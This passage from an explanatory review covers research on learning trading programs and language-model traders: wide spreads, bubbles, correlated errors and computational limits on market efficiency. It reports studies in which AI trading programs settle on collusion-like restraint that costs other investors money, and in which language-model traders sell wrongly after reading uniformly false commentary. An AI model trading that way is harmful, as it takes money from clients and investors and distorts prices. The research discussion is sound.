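tries. If undercutting gains 0.02 per client and profits vary by 2, that takes 10,000 tries. Even then the comparison points the wrong way about one time in six. The table applies the formula to the market that Colliard and colleagues simulated, for a program that undercuts its rival by 0.10.

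| Price both programs charge | Average gain from undercutting | Standard deviation of the gain | Tries until the gain equals its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 35 |
| 5.00 | 0.29 | 1.50 | 27 |
| 4.00 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 54 |
| 3.50 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 140 |
| 3.00 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 3,400 |

The gain from undercutting shrinks towards zero as the price falls, but the noise hardly changes. The 12,500 experiments, spread over 139 prices, amount to about 90 tries of each. That is plenty for learning to undercut a price of 8 but far too few for a price of 3. The calculation is rough, because a program also charges a price whenever that price has the highest Q-value, and because its rival's price keeps changing.

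The update rule also limits what the program can learn. With α at 0.01, old results fade so quickly that a Q-value is about as noisy as a plain average of 200 results, however often the program has tried the price, so the program could reliably detect the gain from undercutting at 4 but never the gain at 3. Colliard and colleagues also tested a version that keeps experimenting and gives each new result less and less weight. Its prices still differed from the competitive price, which they attributed to the rival's changing behaviour. When they fixed the rival's price at 5, the other program learned to undercut it. On average it reached 4.90 after about 46,000 clients, and 4.90 was its most common price at the end.

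The same reasoning explains why the markup is smaller when clients are informed. Informed clients buy less often when the share is worth 0, which is when the seller would make its largest profit. Results therefore vary less, and the program learns more from each one. For a program that charges 4.90 against a rival's 5, the variance is 1.8 instead of 2.9.

Game theorists call such an outcome a self-confirming equilibrium. Each program has a fairly accurate estimate for the price it charges and a wrong one for the prices it has stopped trying, and it receives no data that would correct the error.

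Retaliation can't be the reason, because these programs can't base their prices on what happened earlier. Neither can keep the other's price up by threatening to cut its own. The outcome also doesn't require informed clients. *Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets*, by Cont and Xiong, models learning market makers with inventory costs and no adverse selection, and their prices can also stay above the competitive level.

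### More rivals, smaller ticks and sudden shocks

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, two market makers are enough to bring the price down to the competitive quote. Colliard and colleagues found that spreads among their learning programs narrowed gradually as the number of programs rose to ten. When ten programs tie at a price of 5, each earns only 0.06 per client, so undercutting gains 0.53, compared with 0.29 when there are two programs. By the same formula, a program needs about six tries instead of 27. Brogaard and Garriott found that spreads on Canadian shares also fell gradually as fast market makers entered.

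Regulators often reduce the tick, the smallest price step, to encourage undercutting. The United States recently cut it from a cent to half a cent for some shares. In the simulations, the average spread widened as the tick shrank from 1 to 0.1, then narrowed slightly as it shrank further. A smaller tick makes undercutting cheaper, but it also gives the programs more prices to try. A program tries each of 13 prices about 960 times when the tick is 1, but each of 1,399 prices only about nine times when the tick is 0.01. When the researchers increased the number of experiments so that every price got 90 tries at every tick size, spreads narrowed steadily as the tick shrank. So the effect of a smaller tick depends on whether firms also retrain their programs.

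The programs also respond more readily to increases in risk than to decreases. After a million clients, Colliard and colleagues widened the gap between the share's two possible values from 4 to 7 for the next 1,000 clients, worsening adverse selection. Although the programs had practically stopped experimenting, their ask rose from about 3 above the average value to almost 4 within a few hundred clients, and it came down only gradually afterwards. When the gap was narrowed to 1 instead, the price did not move. A loss lowers the Q-value of the current price until another price has a higher one, whereas an unexpected profit raises it, so the program keeps the current price.

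In another version, two clients in a row traded the same share before its value became known. After the first client buys, the competitive price rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The programs raised their price from 4.80 to 5.80, and hardly lowered it when the first client did not buy. Part of the increase after a purchase therefore doesn't reflect the share's value, and later prices would tend to reverse it. The programs had less training in setting prices after a purchase, because the first client bought only about 30 percent of the time and each program treated selling the share, splitting the sale and losing it to the rival as three separate situations.

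### Why firms may not train their programs to compete

Programs that experiment for longer end up closer to the competitive price, so a firm might try to win all the clients by training its program better than its rival's. Colliard and colleagues tested whether this would be profitable by having one firm change α, β or both while the other kept the original settings. The firm did not earn significantly more with any of the alternatives than with the original settings, even after 1,000 runs. Lowering α to 0.001 cut its profit from 0.28 to 0.10 per client.

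A firm that undercuts its rival gains for a while, but the rival then earns nothing, tries other prices and lowers its own. Both end up splitting the sales at a lower price. For the same reason, even a dealer who understood the market perfectly would gain little by constantly undercutting such a program. This is a more serious problem than the weakness of Q-learning, because firms that know how to build a more competitive program may still not want one.

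HEC Paris adds that programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete, and that markets change too quickly for that. However, this argument assumes the programs start with only a list of prices. Das's program, which had a model of how orders relate to value, came very close to the competitive quote.

### Informed traders that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses learning programs as the informed traders in a market based on Kyle's. Kyle's single insider closes half of the gap between price and value. Two competing insiders close two-thirds, because neither considers how its own trades worsen the price for the other.

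Suppose two insiders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, and each share bought raises the price by 0.005. The table leaves out noise traders.

| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Price afterwards | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 667 and 667 | 106.67 | 2,222 and 2,222 |
| Both hold back | 500 and 500 | 105.00 | 2,500 and 2,500 |
| Only one holds back | 500 and 750 | 106.25 | 1,875 and 2,812 |

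Both traders do better if they both buy less, but each is tempted to buy more. Buying less also leaves the price 5 below the value instead of 3.33.

In the simulated market, a new asset trades in every period and pays out at the end of it, like an option on its last day. A market maker sets the price to avoid both large inventories and large pricing errors. Besides noise traders, the market has investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is below the asset's average value. If there are many of these investors, the market maker mainly sets a price at which they will take the other side of the orders. If there are few, it mainly tries to work out the asset's value from the orders, as in Kyle's model.

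Each program chooses among 15 order sizes. Unlike the market makers of Colliard and colleagues, it can react to the past, because it sees the last period's price and value as well as the current value. It keeps a Q-value for every combination of what it sees (the state s) and what it orders (x), which makes 46,500 numbers. After each period it updates one of them:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [ π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′) ]

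The last term is the highest Q-value in the next state, s′, multiplied by ρ = 0.95 to discount later profits slightly. A program can therefore learn when an order that earns a high profit now leads to a state with low later profits.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market, each lasting until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. On average, the programs earned more than competing traders would but less than a perfect cartel would. This happened in markets with little noise trading and in those with a lot, but for different reasons.

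### Punishing an aggressive order

When noise trading is light and many investors ignore news, the price closely reflects what informed traders did. A program can use a price-trigger strategy, responding to a price far from the average value with a large order in the next period, which worsens the price for everyone. The threat of this response keeps each trader's orders small.

The programs arrived at this pattern without reasoning about each other:

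- Early on, when all of them order at random, large orders earn the most and get the highest Q-values.
- As experiments become rare, they all place large orders, profits fall and those Q-values sink.
- Occasional experiments then show that small orders pay better after periods when the price moved only moderately. Small orders keep the price moves moderate, so this state keeps coming back.
- After a strong price move, large orders still look best, and these act as the punishment.

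With two programs and very light noise trading, average profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, or three-quarters of the way to the cartel level.

To check the mechanism, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to the trained market. An extra order equal to 0.25 percent of a program's usual order brought no response. Extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent made the programs trade much more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and somewhat more aggressively in the one after. The best evidence came from retraining the programs without letting them see the last price, which eliminated their extra profit.

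### Dropping large orders after bad luck

Dou and colleagues prove that trigger strategies can't work when noise trading is heavy, because traders can infer little from the price about what other informed traders did. The same is true when few investors ignore news, because informed traders must then trade cautiously to hide what they know, and noise dominates the price. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, because of a flaw in how they learn.

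Suppose a program's Q-value is 10 for a large order and 9 for a small one, and its learning rate α is 0.01. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time, and the large order loses 200. Its Q-value drops to 7.9, so the program switches to small orders and rarely tries large ones again, which leaves the estimate too low. If noise traders had sold instead and the order had gained 220, its Q-value would have risen to 12.1. The program would have kept placing large orders, and further results would have brought the estimate back down to about 10. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs drop them too often, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

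The programs all end up placing smaller orders than they would under competition, although none of them tracks the others' orders. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order in a market with heavy noise, it earned more that period at the other's expense. The other program did not react, and the first went back to its usual orders.

The table shows which mechanism appeared in which market. Dou and colleagues call price triggers "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

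| Investors who ignore news | Light noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
| Few | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |

With many such investors, extra profits are highest when noise trading is very light or very heavy, and lowest in between, because more noise makes trigger strategies harder to sustain but makes over-pruning worse. Colliard and colleagues point out that the second effect resembles their own finding that market makers competed less when profits were noisier.

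### What holding back does to the market

Under either mechanism, higher extra profits came with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. In the example with two insiders, orders are a quarter smaller when both hold back, so this measure falls by 44 percent.

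Who loses money to the two programs depends on the market. With light noise and many investors who ignore news, the programs earned about 54 each per period, and those investors lost 108. With heavy noise, the programs earned about as much, but the investors lost 88 and the noise traders 20. Market makers roughly broke even in both cases.

Adding informed programs eventually increases competition, as adding market makers does. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of informed programs from two to nine, the programs became less able to hold back together. With light noise, this decline began at four programs. Making the programs less patient also weakened the trigger strategies but had little effect on over-pruning.

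Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If a period lasts one second, that is between three and more than 8,000 years of American trading hours. No market stays the same for that long, so programs are unlikely to learn this by trading with real money. Dou and colleagues reply that firms commonly train them in simulated markets first, which removes the time limit but makes the result depend on how the firm simulates its rivals.

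### Bubbles and coordinated selling

Small orders make prices slow to reach value, but coordinated traders could push prices away from it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models a market with a few informed traders, investors who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited means to bet against a mispricing. The informed traders can buy heavily together, let the trend followers push the price up further, and then sell together at a profit. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), which features Dou and Goldstein, describes this as manipulating the investors who follow trends.

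A plan to push up a price together and then sell gradually is harder to keep to than a habit of placing small orders. Suppose two traders have pushed a share worth 100 up to 130. Whoever sells first gets close to 130 and leaves the other with a lower price, so each has a reason to break the plan once the bubble is large. Programs that look only at the next trade would not build such a bubble on purpose, so the concern is about programs that plan many steps ahead.

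### Is it collusion?

The finance writer Aaron Brown objects to calling such behaviour collusion. His objection is strong for over-pruning, because two programs that have each become too cautious after bad luck have not agreed on anything, and neither responds to what the other does. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating. They accept that over-pruning might not count as collusion in the narrower usage of Calvano and colleagues, who did early work on Q-learning sellers in ordinary markets.

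The word "collusion" fits price triggers better than over-pruning, because the programs punish an aggressive order and hiding past prices from them restores competition. But the test in competition law is communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither. Clients and other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding past prices would not fix over-pruning, which needs a better learning method.

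### Better learning rules

Both groups of researchers used Q-learning, and a different method may reach competitive prices. Onger and Foscari's proof that some learning programs approach the zero-profit quotes applies to methods with no internal regret, meaning that a program would not have earned more in the long run by always replacing one of its quotes with another. The market makers of Colliard and colleagues fall far short of this condition. When both charge 5, each would have earned 0.29 more per client by charging 4.90 every time, so a program with no internal regret could not settle at 5.

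Such programs approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of quotes in which no market maker gains by switching from one quote to another. Under the proof's conditions, every such pattern is close to the zero-profit quotes. Onger and Foscari cite earlier work showing that related learning rules exclude some of the high-price outcomes found among sellers in ordinary markets.

The proof shows that learning by trial and error does not have to stop short of competition. It doesn't show how quickly programs get there, and slow learning was the problem in the simulations with a million clients. A small tick brings the theoretical limit closer to the competitive quote but gives a program more quotes to learn about. The trader in Onger and Foscari's market always trades, whereas the clients of Colliard and colleagues often walked away, which was one source of the noise. The proof also assumes that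 every market maker uses such a rule, and the experiments with α and β cast doubt on whether firms would choose to.

More capable programs may not bring prices closer to value either. In ABIDES-MARL, a system for training several learning traders together in a simulated order book, programs with simple decision rules produced gradual price discovery, much as in Kyle's model, while programs with more flexible rules distorted the price.

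## The view that language-model traders sharpen prices but err together

Programs that learn to trade by trial and error start with no knowledge and may need millions of trades to learn. A language model can estimate what a share is worth and place an order without practice, because it has learned a great deal about finance from its training text. If its information is good, its trades should move the price towards the share's value. But if many traders use the same few models, or models with similar training, they may all make the same mistake.

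In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Simonian (2026) argues that prices increasingly reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information. If that interpretation is wrong, a price can reflect all public information and still be far from the asset's value. Simonian offers a framework, and the evidence for it has to come largely from experiments, where the asset's value is known.

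### How a language model trades in an experiment

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, set up markets of 20 traders that all ran on the same language model. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 percent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. After 20 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout, and the experimenters told the traders this in the instructions.

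These models keep no memory between requests, so the simulation sent each trader a new message every period. It listed the trader's cash and shares, its latest trades, its own notes from the previous period, and recent prices, trading volumes and dividends. The trader replied in a fixed format with an analysis, price forecasts up to ten periods ahead, its orders and new notes. Each order was to buy or sell a given quantity at a whole-number price. Traders could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own.

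A call auction then collected all the orders and set the price at which the most shares would trade. Suppose buyers bid for two shares at 17, three at 15 and four at 13, while sellers offer two at 13, two at 15 and five at 16. At 15, buyers want five shares and sellers offer four, so four shares trade. At 13, 16 or 17, only two would trade, so the price is 15.

### Prices above a known value

Averaged over 14 models, the price rose above 14 in the early periods, peaked and fell back, much as it does when people trade in such experiments. Trading was heaviest near the peak. Someone who pays 17 for a share in the last period gets back 14.70 on average, while 17 held in cash grows to 17.85. Paying 17 earlier therefore makes sense only if the trader expects to sell at a high price.

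The models differed widely. The typical distance between price and value was 10.7 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the 14 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how any current model would price the share.

Ouyang and Sui found two human habits both in models that priced the share well and in models that priced it badly. The first is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. When the price was above what a trader had paid, the trader was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. Accounting for the trader's forecasts reduced the difference to 2 to 3 points, a small effect. The second is extrapolation. After the price rose 10 percent in the latest period, traders' forecasts of growth over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 points higher, although the share's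 underlying value never changed.

Forecasts of a rise led to more buying, and when buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next period, which encouraged further forecasts of a rise. The traders acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors do. This may be partly because each model wrote its forecasts immediately before its orders, in the same reply.

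The researchers also had another language model grade the traders' notes from 0 to 1 for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, scores were 0.21 higher for buying an overpriced share to resell it and 0.18 higher for following the trend. Many traders evidently recognised the overpricing and bought anyway.

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every trader's prompt to encourage or discourage one habit at a time. Without these instructions, the average price was 16.96.

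| Habit | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing in a new era | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following the trend | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fearing losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The paper describes these figures as scores for each habit, but its scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures are almost certainly average prices. Ten of the 20 habits made no statistically clear difference. Encouraging traders to fear losses brought the price closest to value.

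Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading programs. But every trader in the experiment received the same instruction. In a real market some firms would leave it out, and they might profit from doing so.

### Comparisons with people

Earlier experiments, by Thomas Henning and others and by Matteo Muntoni, found that older language models were less prone to bubbles than people. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market copied from an experiment with human participants that economists published in 2008. Six traders forecast the price over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. They placed no orders, because a formula turned their forecasts into the price:

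price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the share is worth 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 479 if everyone forecasts 500, so even wild forecasts largely come true. The traders knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

The table counts a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

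| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, and three stayed at or very near the share's value of 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Saxena and colleagues attribute these differences to ability, arguing that weak models do not extrapolate in sophisticated ways, models of middling ability do, and the strongest calculate the share's value. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

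Prior knowledge of the original experiment may have helped the strongest models, since Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini could identify it and its main result when the researchers asked them directly. Dividing 3 by 0.05 is also much easier than valuing a real company.

These models stopped forecasting 60 when others in the market forecast something else. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, and about half of 50 runs produced a bubble, though only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. They also placed one stronger model, either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. If the five copies forecast 500 and the sixth model forecasts 60, the price is 409, and a forecast that misses the price by more than 7 earns nothing. Both stronger models soon abandoned 60 and followed the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned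 536 per period, against 388 for the Qwen copies, and bubbles formed and burst faster with it in the market. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and earned 320 per period, against 406 for the copies, and bubbles formed more slowly.

### Good information and bad information

Traders in real markets get imperfect signals about a value that changes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a share whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each language-model trader saw the price, its recent history, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the value, and could buy, sell or hold. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round the price moved in proportion to net buying per trader.

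For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to value as the share of language-model traders rose. When there were no random traders left, the average distance from value was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning therefore left the price further from value. Sonnet, the highest scorer, responded least to a given mispricing and so corrected it more slowly.

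The comparison with random traders is a weak test, since a one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would presumably have passed too. The result does show that language models reliably follow a good signal.

The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every trader's message in every round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, all three models still kept the price closer to value than random traders did, and every order pushed it in the right direction. In another version, the traders read in all eight pieces that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and that they should use a lower one. If the value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still 100, traders who believe this commentary conclude that the share is worth less than 100 and sell.

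With this false commentary, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. The more language-model traders there were, the further the price now was from value. With no random traders left, the distance was five to seven times what random traders alone produced. The distance was again largest with the strongest model.

The test is extreme because every source agreed, the falsehood lasted for the whole session, and no trader had another way to check it. A person with only those messages might also have sold. The damage came from false information that all the traders shared, and it would arise even if each trader used a different model.

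### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose each of N traders makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error adds up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divides the total by N²:

Var(average error) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as traders join, but the second does not depend on N. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and a large crowd's average error is close to zero. Otherwise the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the standard deviation of the average error when each trader's own error has a standard deviation of 10.

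| Traders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The last column uses roughly the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, removed the part of each order explained by the gap between price and value, and compared the remainders. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. The remainder includes sensible responses to things like price trends or analysts' views, so not all of it is error.

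Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and pairs built by the same company did not clearly differ from the others. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

Better models do not necessarily raise the floor, because it depends on σ² as well as ρ. If a better model raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts σ² from 4 to 1, the floor falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that ability can affect both, but they relate it only to ρ.

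The highest estimate of the correlation between models' errors comes from a study of real shares. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy at least 95 percent of the time, even after the market had fallen. Each model was right about 60 percent of the time over the following month or so. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. The majority call was right 59.9 percent of the time, but would have been right 64.9 percent of the time if the errors had been independent.

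Their joint Buys did beat the general rise in these stocks by 7 to 9 percentage points, so the shared view contained some information. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Zhang did not count hold recommendations as calls. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells, more than a quarter of its calls, and most of them must have come on days when at least one of the others made no call. The sample also covers only one market over nine months.

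### When shared views move the whole market

Correlated views do not necessarily push the whole market away from value. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated programs that invest many clients' money in 20 stocks, with price movements based on real returns from 1990 to 2022. The programs follow fixed rules, but Kohli based the correlation of their views on measurements of real language models, including one by Ross and colleagues.

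A very large crowd whose views have correlation ρ is equivalent to only 1/ρ independent investors. Kohli puts this number at about 2.0, because one company's chatbot had 80.5 percent of worldwide use in September 2026. Spreading clients evenly over very many providers would raise it only to 3.5, because the views of models from different companies are also correlated.

In the simulation, programs that favored the same stock mostly bought it by selling others, so individual stocks were mispriced while the market as a whole hardly moved. Diversifying the providers made no measurable difference to the worst market-wide falls.

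Those falls came from automatic safety rules. Some programs sold shares when prices became more volatile, and others halved a client's holdings after a 15 percent loss. Because many programs applied similar rules on the same day, their sales lowered prices and triggered more sales. When such programs managed 5 percent of the market, their selling lowered the market by at least 1.4 percent in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When they managed 15 percent, the figure was 2.2 percent. Kohli cut that figure by 63 percent by varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over five days and capping the programs' trading under stress.

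Concentration mattered more when a model misread the news. An error in the dominant provider's model lowered the market by about 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for one of ten equal providers. When every provider's model made the same error, the market fell by about 1.2 percent however the clients were divided, so diversity helped only when the error was confined to one provider.

The programs' effect also depended on how fast prices fell. Kohli replayed past crashes with the programs managing 10 percent of the market. They deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7 percent by 8.6 percentage points, but not the slower fall of 2008, when they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The simulation has no arbitrageurs who buy when prices fall below value. Such traders could soften these falls, or worsen them by selling ahead of the programs.

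### Whether different models correct one another

If models err in different directions, a mixed population should do better than copies of one model. Ouyang and Sui ran markets with 12 traders from each of two models. Some pairs of models produced price errors between those of the two models alone, but others did as badly as the worse model.

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, compared orders in markets with one model family to orders in mixed markets. The mixed markets had 15 traders, five from each of three small model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. After the announcement that a company would issue new shares, markets with only Mistral traders received only buy orders, and those with only Qwen traders received only sell orders. Four of 30 mixed markets had orders on only one side.

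But a mixed population doesn't guarantee a mixed set of orders, because traders can hold instead of trading. When the researchers added explanations to a plain announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, and the total across the 30 markets went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. Rewording the announcement of new shares changed the mix of families trading just as much, but their reactions cancelled out, and net selling was 29 orders with one wording and 26 with the other. The experiment can't show which wording would have made prices more accurate, because the shares had no set value and a deep supply of standing orders kept their prices nearly still.

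Li and Bandyopadhyay also cite a replication of a classic herding experiment, in which language models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than the finance professionals in the original study.

Even copies of one model can disagree. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 identical instructions to act as investors in a fund. Each could withdraw 1 immediately or wait. Waiting paid more the stronger the fund was, but every early withdrawal forced the fund to sell assets at a loss. At a strength of 0.6 on the researchers' scale, an investor who waited would receive 1.20 if everyone waited and 0.79 if the other 29 left. An investor therefore does best to wait if all the others wait and to leave if they all leave.

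In such cases the copies split. Their written reasoning showed that some expected the others to wait, some thought the others equally likely to wait or withdraw, and some guarded against the worst case. When the researchers gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the copies settled on nearly the same rule for when to withdraw, close to the one that theory predicts. (Q-learning investors coordinated more easily but withdrew too often when the fund could default.) The correlation between language-model traders therefore depends on the problem as well as the model, and can be low when several answers are reasonable.

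## The view that computation limits how efficient prices can be

Language-model traders may leave a price wrong because they all misread the same facts. A price can also be wrong because nobody has had time to work out what the facts imply, as with exact prices for bets on combinations of matches. Some economists and computer scientists argue that the time needed for computation limits how accurate prices can be in markets in general.

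### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists judge a method by how its number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is in P.

A problem belongs to NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not one can find a solution that fast. In the knapsack problem, for example, each purchase has a cost and a profit, and the question is whether some set of purchases fits a budget and earns at least a target profit. Checking a proposed set only requires adding up its costs and profits, but finding one by trial and error is much slower, because 40 purchases allow about 1.1 trillion sets and each further purchase doubles the number.

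Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether NP contains any problems outside P. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can test candidate solutions one after another, reusing the same memory. The hardest problems in it, the PSPACE-complete ones, are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones and probably harder.

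Most experts think P and NP differ. On 24 November, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 percent. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated the question as open.

### Maymin's argument

Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that markets can be weak-form efficient, with prices reflecting everything in the record of past prices, only if P equals NP. He starts with a record of n daily price moves, each up or down. A trader could have bought, sold short or stayed out each day, so there are 3ⁿ possible lists of positions. What any one list would have earned can be calculated in one pass through the data.

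Maymin points out that this count proves nothing, because one of the lists will always be right every day by chance. He therefore defines a strategy as a rule that sets whether to hold the asset based on the last t moves, with the same pattern always leading to the same decision. A strategy is profitable if it would have earned more than some amount K. Choosing K requires a theory of normal returns, so the joint-hypothesis problem applies here too.

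There are still a great many rules. Ten up-or-down moves form 1,024 patterns, and a rule can say "buy" or "stay out" after each, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. (Maymin gives the number as 2ᵗ⁺¹, or 2,048, but that counts pairs of a pattern and a choice instead of complete rules.) Yet finding the best rule is easy. Suppose t is 2 and the record shows these results:

| Last two moves | Total price change on the days that followed | Best choice |
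|---|---|---|
| Up, up | +4 | Buy |
| Up, down | −3 | Stay out |
| Down, up | +5 | Buy |
| Down, down | −1 | Stay out |

The best of the 16 possible rules earns 9. One can find it without comparing all 16, because the choice made after one pattern does not affect the choices after the others. A record of n days contains at most n patterns, so a longer lookback does not make this search slow. Maymin accepts that a market with one asset and no budget limit could be efficient even if P and NP differ.

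The difficulty comes from a shared budget. Suppose an investor has 100 dollars and cannot borrow. One purchase costs 60 dollars and earns 9, and two others cost 50 each and earn 7 each. The first earns the most per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, which together earn 14. The choices depend on one another, so the investor faces the knapsack problem.

Maymin also assumes that traders look back further as the record grows, for instance over a twentieth of it. With a fixed lookback, the list of patterns to search would stop growing. He concludes that if P and NP differ, the search will eventually exceed the combined capacity of all people and computers. Dividing the work among many traders only delays this. He cites a poll in which 9 percent of 100 computer scientists expected P to equal NP and a survey in which 8 percent of nearly 650 finance professors generally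 disagreed that the American stock market is weak-form efficient. If his argument is right, the majority views in the two fields can't both be correct.

### What the budget does and does not make hard

The knapsack problem arises for a single investor who cannot afford to trade every profitable pattern. Other investors can trade the patterns this investor leaves out. Each pattern is easy to find by itself, so competition could remove them all without any investor computing the best combination.

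The knapsack problem is also much easier to solve with share prices than its NP-completeness suggests. A standard method works through the possible budgets one cent at a time, so it takes roughly as many steps as the number of possible purchases times the number of cents in the budget. For 1,000 possible purchases and a million dollars, that is 100 billion steps, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer. The problem is NP-complete only because its definition allows amounts with any number of digits, whereas share prices have only a few digits.

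Maymin's budget covers all the chosen purchases together, as if they came up on the same day, but a real investor can reuse money from day to day. In a more realistic version, each day would have its own limit, and buying after one pattern could rule out buying after another whenever both appeared on the same day. That version might be harder to solve, but Maymin does not analyse it.

NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest inputs, and typical ones may be easy. Maymin agrees that programs often solve such problems quickly or find near-solutions, but he replies that near-solutions matter little in finance because the few strategies a search misses may be very valuable. This reply fails for the knapsack problem, where fast methods can guarantee a profit within 1 percent of the best possible.

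Computing power also grows. Maymin himself relies on this when he argues that if P equals NP, markets will become efficient even if the polynomial is enormous, because exponentially growing power overtakes any polynomial. It would also overtake a running time that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, requires exponential time. Growing computing power could therefore make some NP-complete searches feasible even if P and NP differ.

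### Longer records and a programmable market

Maymin predicts that markets become less efficient as price records lengthen or become more detailed, because unknown patterns get harder to find. He illustrates this with momentum, a strategy that buys the shares that rose most over the past six months, sells those that did worst and holds both positions for another six. He chose it because traders probably did not know it before a 1993 paper, from which he takes these returns:

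| Period | Return | Monthly share records by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–1940 | −6.56% | 125,000 |
| 1941–1965 | 3.65% | 459,000 |
| 1965–1989 | 5.10% | 1,753,000 |

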